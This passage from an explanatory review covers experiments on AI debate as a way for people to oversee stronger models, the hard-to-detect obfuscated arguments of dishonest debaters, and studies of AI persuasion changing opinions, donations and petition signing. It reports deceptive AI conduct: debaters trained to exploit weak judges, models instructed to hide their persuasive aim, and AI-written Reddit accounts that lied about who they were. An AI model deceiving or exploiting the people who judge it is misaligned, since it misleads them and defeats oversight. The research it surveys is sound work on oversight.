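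Human judges provide only slight evidence for the same pattern. Michael and colleagues' judges were more accurate in debate with human advisers than with GPT-4 (84% vs. 78%) and less accurate in consultancy (74% vs. 80%), but neither difference was statistically significant. These AI results are also now mainly of historical interest, because later models have proved much better at arguing for falsehoods and have even out-persuaded elite human debaters in writing.

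### Judges who already have an opinion

People in the story experiments had no reason to prefer one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and could cite sources that the researchers gave it.

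Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The difference was largest among people with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Sceptics improved in both set-ups, with no statistically significant advantage for debate. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with LLMs as judges, so the study doesn't show whether debate helps people judge those claims.

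Consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but a single dishonest consultant still often misled judges who had been right. Judges changed a wrong answer about three-quarters of the time when a consultant argued against it, and a correct answer about half the time.

Debate also left people with a better sense of how much they knew. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and what turns out to be true, so lower scores are better. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, slightly worse than people did after debates but better than they did after consultancies.

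### A test with a newer model

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the adviser. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters had no private text to quote from. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one session.

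Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The improvement after debate is encouraging but uncertain. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had roughly 90 people and the consultancy group roughly 80, so the final gap of about 9 points between them could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so people guessing again, with an even chance of being right, could account for some of the rise.

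Combining judgments gave better results. When Carro and colleagues grouped human judges and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Debate was less reliable with LLMs as judges. It helped GPT-5.2 but made Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, much less accurate.

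The table brings together the experiments that compared debate with consultancy. Where two starting figures appear, the first is for consultancy.

| Study | Advisers | Human judges' accuracy without advice | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Humans | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
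| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61% and 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% and 41% | 49% | 58% |

Judges did best when debaters could quote a text that settled the question, and worst when there was no such text. This fits Irving and colleagues' warning that debate needs evidence nobody can fake. However, the experiments also differed in their subjects, models and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

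None of these comparisons separates the effect of rebuttal from the effect of simply hearing both sides. *Confirmation bias* describes a method that does, double consultancy, in which the judge sees an argument for each answer. Double consultancy was the strongest alternative to debate in an earlier study of models trained to debate. In Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment, judges who read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the counter-arguments and 72.2% after. Much of the protection may therefore come from having a second source of evidence, whether or not it rebuts the first.

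### How judges and debaters changed tactics

Michael and colleagues showed everyone the right answer after each session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Judges learned to push a lone consultant for more evidence. Asking for evidence in favour of the other answer often failed, because a dishonest consultant could say that the story contained none. Judges did better when they asked for evidence against the other answer, requested the text around a quotation, or described how the other answer might be true and made the consultant disprove it.

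Dishonest consultants also adapted by learning to seem cooperative, especially when a judge grew suspicious. Judges advised each other not to trust a consultant just for being responsive. With GPT-4, judges could use simpler tricks, such as asking for a summary of the whole story, which often gave away the right answer. Newer models may not make that mistake. The researchers didn't test how much each tactic improved accuracy.

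Human consultants, who had no opponent, quoted about 402 characters per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together, although the limits on quotation were the same. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges demanded more proof from consultants because nobody challenged them. In a debate, a claim that the opponent leaves unchallenged is easier to believe. Rahman and colleagues found that AI debaters presented conflicting evidence and pointed out inconsistencies more often than AI consultants did.

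Judges in the story debates usually turned against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to. This didn't always help them, because debaters arguing for the right answer sometimes misread the story and looked like liars, and at least one lied on purpose to help their case. The opponent could then expose that lie and lead the judge to the wrong answer.

Judges moved toward the right answer faster in debate than in consultancy. Michael and colleagues measured how much each round raised the probability that a judge assigned to the right answer, and found an average gain of 0.09 bits per round in human debates and 0.01 in human consultancies. Apart from a small penalty for each extra round, a judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of that probability, so confident mistakes lowered it sharply. A judge scored −1 for saying 50% and about −4.3 for being 95% sure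 of the wrong answer. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so in consultancy they would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping.

Debate didn't make judges reliably cautious. Judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right only 88% of the time. In a third of the debates where the judge was wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round or right after changing their mind, before anyone could challenge their latest reasoning. One more round might have prevented some of those errors. Khan and colleagues' judges, by contrast, tended to be underconfident. Including only judgments made with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

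### Errors that nobody can locate

In most of these debates, the honest side could point to a particular line or fact. But Barnes and Christiano (2020) found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. Their debates were between people, mainly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Researchers call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument.

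Suppose a false conclusion depends on 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but every step looks plausible. If the judge has time to examine only one step and the honest debater has to guess which, the chance of finding the error is 1%. In the debate about primes, the honest debater could always tell which half to challenge because it could count the primes itself. Here it can't tell which step to challenge, because it doesn't know the right answer to each part of the problem.

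The judge can't reject an argument just for being long, because a sound one might also need 100 steps. Asking about each step may not help either. If every step has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An honest debater might have to say that each step is probably right but the conclusion is probably wrong, which is consistent but may sound evasive to a judge.

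Breaking a problem into smaller ones doesn't automatically expose deception. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument an AI can follow in a few steps may be impossibly long when written out in steps a person can check. A debate therefore has to follow only one path through the smaller problems, and someone has to know which path leads to the error.

One theoretical reply reduces the work an honest debater has to do. The original proposal assumed that the honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps, which quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which it needs only a polynomial number, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. But according to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, in debates that repeatedly break a problem into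 parts, a dishonest debater could still set its opponent a problem that was too hard to solve, with little computation of its own.

In prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, one AI, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The estimator can then express doubt about an argument without knowing which step is wrong. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only under certain conditions, including that small changes in those probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Nobody has established how many of the arguments people care about meet these conditions.

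Obfuscated arguments weren't a significant problem in the story debates, where confusion contributed to only about 4% of mistakes. But those questions came from short texts, and the debaters could quote the relevant lines. Arguments about science or policy can draw on far more evidence and involve much longer chains of reasoning. Training could also teach debaters to exploit judges. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training with a weaker LLM as the judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

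As a stopgap, Michael and colleagues suggest letting judges say they are unsure when a debate becomes too complicated. This would keep judges from confidently accepting a false conclusion, if they can tell when they no longer understand the debate. But it would also give a dishonest debater a reason to make the debate confusing, because an undecided judge is better for it than a loss.

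## What logical argument alone does to behaviour

Judges in a debate only have to choose an answer, but in other settings a person can accept an argument and still not act on it. Someone might agree that factory farming is wrong and decide to give up bacon, but eat it again the next morning. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only changes in opinion, so they can't show whether good reasoning changes what people do.

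The best evidence on how logical argument alone affects behaviour comes from experiments in which philosophers and psychologists tested honest, human-written arguments about giving to charity and eating meat.

### Believing, intending and acting

*Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a paper on AI avatars that encourage sustainable habits, warns that AI's effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour aren't interchangeable. Lin and colleagues' election experiments, for example, measured voting intentions, which "aren't the same as actual votes", as David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). He says about one in ten people in Canada and Poland switched their intended vote, and about one in 25 in the United States.

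People can state an intention without giving anything up, but acting on it takes money, time or the sacrifice of something they enjoy. An argument can therefore change a belief without changing behaviour. The reverse also happens, as when someone who has supported a cause for years signs a petition only because somebody finally asked.

"Argument alone" here means reasons without a story, a picture, an emotional appeal or social pressure. Its effect is hard to isolate, because reasons for helping people usually mention someone who needs help. The premise "Malaria kills children", for example, is also upsetting. Someone also has to present the argument, and people may respond to a teacher's authority or to being asked directly. Designing the control group is also difficult, because reading anything about a charity might remind people to give.

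### Philosophers try to raise money

*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four experiments on whether a philosophical argument could make people more generous. Online participants read an argument for giving, a story about a child whose life donations had improved, or both. Control groups read a passage from a middle-school physics textbook or a description of some charities. The researchers asked some people how much they would give, which measures only an intention. In tests with real money, participants learned of a surprise bonus and could donate part of it.

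In the early tests, the stories raised donations but the arguments did not. People who read an argument gave about as much as people who read a control text about physics, and roughly a dollar less than people who read a story. The researchers tried several versions of the argument, with 100 to 200 participants for each, and none clearly beat the control. Groups of that size were large enough to detect the effect of a story, but they could miss a small effect.

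Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, wondered whether his team was just bad at writing arguments, so he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman announced a competition in *Philosophy Contest* (2019). The prize was $1,000, half of it for a charity of the winner's choice. Entries couldn't tell a story, mention real people or events, or use pictures or vivid descriptions. The organisers wanted an argument, not an appeal to pity, as Marginal Revolution's *Can Philosophy Make People Generous?* (2020) explains.

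The contest organisers received 90 entries, mostly from professional philosophers, psychologists and behavioural economists, and picked 20 to test. All five finalists beat the control text, raising the average donation by around 45%. The philosophers Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer wrote the winning entry, but two other entries did nearly as well, so a repeat of the test could easily have produced a different winner.

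### Whether the logic did the work

*What types of argument convince people* (2024) describes the winning argument. It tells readers that $25 can save a child in a developing country from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and asks what they would give to save their own child from blindness. Written out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. A donation of $25 can prevent a child from going blind.
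2. You would pay far more than $25 to prevent your own child from going blind.
3. Another child's sight matters at least a small fraction as much as your own child's.
4. So you have a good reason to donate $25.

The third step requires only a weak assumption. If a reader would pay $25,000 to save their own child's sight, another child's sight needs to matter only a thousandth as much (25 ÷ 25,000) for a $25 donation to be worthwhile. Few people would say it matters less than that. The argument's soundness also depends on the $25 figure, which most participants would have taken on trust. A dishonest fundraiser could use the same logic with a made-up lower price.

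The argument doesn't rely on logic alone. It follows the rule against vivid description, but its second step gets readers to imagine their own child going blind, which may move them more than any description could. A test could keep the reasoning and change the subject, for example by asking readers what they would pay to repair their own roof and then what they would give to repair a stranger's. If donations rose much less, the thought of a blind child probably accounted for most of the original effect.

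Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, tested an argument against an emotional appeal in a preregistered experiment. Their argument, based on one Singer published in 1972, was that if you passed a child drowning in a shallow pond, you would be obliged to wade in, even if it ruined your clothes. Since distance makes no moral difference, the argument continued, you are also obliged to help a distant child whom you could save at a similar cost.

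Many people feel that distance matters, so the researchers added an evolutionary explanation for that feeling. Humans evolved in small groups and could help only people nearby, so we would feel more strongly about nearby victims whether or not they mattered more. The feeling is therefore poor evidence that nearby victims matter more.

This argument increased donations, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of a well-tested emotional appeal with a picture of a single child in need, though the experiment may have missed a real difference. The argument also contains a small invented story about a drowning child. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Want to Spark Charity?* (2020), the results also count against the idea that giving reasons inevitably weakens an emotional appeal.

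Other rational appeals have done worse. In *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025) call the evidence on rational appeals and moral behaviour inconclusive because results vary between studies, whereas emotional appeals have been shown to work. Arguments can clearly increase donations, but in the most successful ones, readers were asked to think about a child in danger.

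### Students who studied meat

The charity experiments measured one decision made minutes after reading. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, tracked what students bought for lunch. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read a philosophy article, attended a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant, and could watch a related video.

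The students then answered a questionnaire, and the researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of them. The students didn't know that anyone was studying their purchases, according to Scientific American, so they had no reason to eat differently to please the researchers. The purchase figures below include only purchases of at least $4.99, which are more likely to be meals.

| | Studied meat | Studied charitable giving |
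|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |
| Purchases containing meat, before the class | 52% | 52% |
| Purchases containing meat, after the class | 45% | 52% |

The class changed what students bought as well as what they said. In a later summary, *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021), Schwitzgebel gives a smaller fall for the same study, from 28% of purchases to 25%, probably because the later figures include cheaper items such as drinks and snacks. The proportional fall is similar, at about 13% (7 ÷ 52) in the earlier figures and 11% (3 ÷ 28) in the later ones.

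In the meat group, 43% called factory-farmed meat unethical, yet 45% of the group's larger purchases contained meat, so at least some students were probably eating meat they had just called unethical. The table can't show how many students changed their minds but not their diet, because the questionnaire covered about 1,000 students and the receipts fewer than half that number. Students could also cut down on meat without giving it up.

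### Argument, video or classmates

Bradford Cokelet called this result evidence that "reason can be in the driver's seat for some people" in a University of Kansas press release quoted in Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*. His co-author Schwitzgebel had predicted that the class would have no effect. *Ethics lesson may hold outside the classroom* reports that Schwitzgebel thinks the video may have had an emotional impact and that rational argument probably contributed least, while Singer and Cokelet give reason a larger role.

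Students in the first study chose whether to watch the video, and those who did may already have cared more about animals, so comparing them with those who didn't would be misleading. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) addressed this with a new study of 730 students. All of them read James Rachels' "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" and discussed it for 50 minutes in small groups, but only half saw a video promoting vegetarianism.

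Rachels argues that causing pain is wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it, that factory farming causes animals a great deal of pain, and that the pleasure of eating meat isn't a good enough reason. Rachels concludes that we shouldn't support factory farming by buying its products.

Students who hadn't seen the video changed their opinions about as much as those who had. Meat purchases fell in both groups, perhaps somewhat more among those who saw the video. The video may have added something, but it wasn't necessary for either change, which makes Schwitzgebel's emotional explanation less likely.

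The replication still can't separate the effect of Rachels's argument from the effect of discussion, because every student who read him also took part in one. A student who has spent 50 minutes hearing classmates criticise factory farming may avoid ordering a burger in front of them, even if unconvinced by Rachels. Teaching assistants may also have influenced students by revealing their own diets. Separating the argument from this social pressure would require one group that only reads the argument and another that discusses meat without reading it. A general change in what students ate that term is a less likely explanation, because meat purchases stayed constant in a comparison group of 226 students who didn't receive the instruction.

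These results are nonetheless the best evidence that reasoned argument can affect everyday behaviour. The students chose and paid for their own food without prompting from the researchers, whereas the charity experiments gave people money and then asked them to donate some of it.

### When an AI asks for donations

The last experiment in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could raise real money. Earlier ones had matched AI against elite debaters. This one compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023.

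Participants chatted in writing for about ten minutes with a canvasser or the AI, without being told which. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political. Everyone then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children.

Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The claim that AI was nearly three times as effective comes from the ratio of these figures (17.2 ÷ 6.4 ≈ 2.7), which is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers runs from 0 to 12.8 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence is more reliable, with an interval of 6.4 to 15.1 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who did gave more.

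The researchers had told Claude to use "impact-efficacy" information, concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which resembles the first step of Lindauer and Singer's argument. But Claude may not have persuaded people through reasons and evidence alone. Participants rated their partners on seven techniques for getting people to donate, and they gave Claude higher scores than the canvassers on all seven. The biggest gaps were in "implementation intentions", which are plans for when and how to act, and "commitment escalation", which leads someone from small agreements to larger ones. The seven also included emotional appeals and making people expect to regret not giving.

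Claude may have used these techniques without being told to, or participants who enjoyed the conversation may have rated it highly on everything. Either way, the experiment didn't include a version of the AI limited to giving reasons or one allowed to lie, so it can't show what logic does alone or how much of the money depended on honest argument.

The comparison with canvassers also favours the AI in some respects. Canvassers usually work face to face, where their manner and appearance can help, but here they had to type. The AI could also supply more information in the same time, which had been its main advantage over the debaters. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the researchers overstate their result, because people decide differently about a fraction of a pound than about a substantial donation.

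About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and detected no effect of the earlier conversation.

### Opinions and actions in the same people

Researchers need to measure both attitudes and behaviour in the same people to find out whether the arguments that change minds also change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that did this with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to get participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. The researchers told the models to conceal that they were trying to persuade, so the conversations were deceptive about their aim, whether or not the models' claims were accurate.

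A person counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and submitted their name and email address. Compared with people who chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling, those who talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

The second experiment compared eight sets of instructions. The table shows the three that increased signing most and the one that increased it least.

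| What the AI did | Increase in people signing |
|---|---|
| Chose freely among all the techniques | 23.7 points |
| Helped people plan when and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Led people from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 points |
| Gave facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 points |

Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion of a petition but the least effective way to get them to sign it. In both experiments, instructions that left people feeling they had learned more also changed their opinions more, but were no more likely to get them to sign.

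The researchers found no correlation between how much each version of the AI changed opinions and how much it increased signing (0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second). With so few versions, these estimates are imprecise. A standard approximation puts the true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 in the first experiment, and between about −0.6 and 0.8 in the second. The results are weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated, but they show that researchers can't safely assume the AI that changes opinions most will also be the best at getting people to act.

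Evidence may still have affected behaviour. The increase of 16.2 points is large, more than two-thirds of what the best instructions achieved, but part of it may have come from something other than the evidence. The AI spent several minutes encouraging people to sign, while the control group talked about an unrelated subject before getting the same opportunity. A simple request might also have persuaded some people, but none of the eight strategies was to ask without giving reasons.

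A further exploratory analysis suggests how effects on opinions and actions can differ. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already had. This pattern makes sense, because a supporter has little room to become more convinced and may only need a reminder or an easy opportunity to sign.

A persuader can therefore change behaviour without changing any belief. If a supporter signs after a true and relevant appeal, the persuader didn't need to deceive them, but it may not have needed much of an argument either. So an estimate of how much belief change depends on false claims could be a poor guide to how much behaviour change depends on them.

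### Why the effects are hard to find outside experiments

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for AI's influence in public life after the American midterm elections in November 2026 and found very little. This may be surprising if AI can change opinions, votes and donations in ten minutes. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, but they lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

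These figures are weak evidence about persuasive conversation. An advertisement made with AI can't answer a voter's objections, and too many other things affect an election result for it to show the effect of advertising alone. The Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

Tadepalli's example of a campaign that used chatbots to text voters is more relevant. Only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. He attributes the gap between experiments and campaigns to attention, because experimenters pay people to read long messages, while a campaign has to interest people who never asked to hear from it. He also suspects that people who volunteer for experiments hold their beliefs weakly, although Costello and colleagues changed the minds of people who believed in conspiracy theories.

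The low response rate could hide a real effect. If the campaign texted 100,000 people, about 1,700 would reply. If one in 25 of those switched their vote, the rate Rand gave for intentions in the American experiment, the campaign would gain about 68 votes. The AI would be as persuasive as it was in the laboratory, but a gain that small among 100,000 people would be almost impossible to detect.

Simon also thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. But he cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. If that is right, limited attention weakens AI persuasion but doesn't make it useless. The estimate is a projection, though, and the text-message campaign suggests that reaching people may be harder than Chen and colleagues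 assumed.

Tadepalli notes that none of the five foreign influence campaigns in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else did. The people running these campaigns had strong reasons to lie and still failed, so freedom to deceive doesn't make up for having no audience. But investigators can report only the campaigns they catch, and they may be more likely to miss the competent ones.

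Linch describes an apparent exception. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI-written accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of human users. They also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor.

This shows that AI can persuade people who don't know they are in an experiment. It doesn't show that the lies were responsible, which would require comparing the same arguments with and without the invented identities. The forum's users have also asked to hear opposing views, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. Linch still rates AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general, and gives more weight to its limited visible impact than to the experiments.

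That could change if persuasion came from an AI that people already use. Someone who asks a chatbot about an election or a medical treatment is already paying attention to it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the companies behind the most capable models could tilt public debate by deciding which positions those models argue for. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical future AI that influences nearly everything a person sees or hears, including what their friends tell them. No current experiment tests that situation.

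Attention also affects which kind of persuasion is likely to work. The students in the meat-ethics classes had an article to read and most of an hour to discuss it. Someone glancing at a text message has no time to follow Rachels' reasoning, so a short false claim may have an advantage there that it wouldn't have in a classroom.
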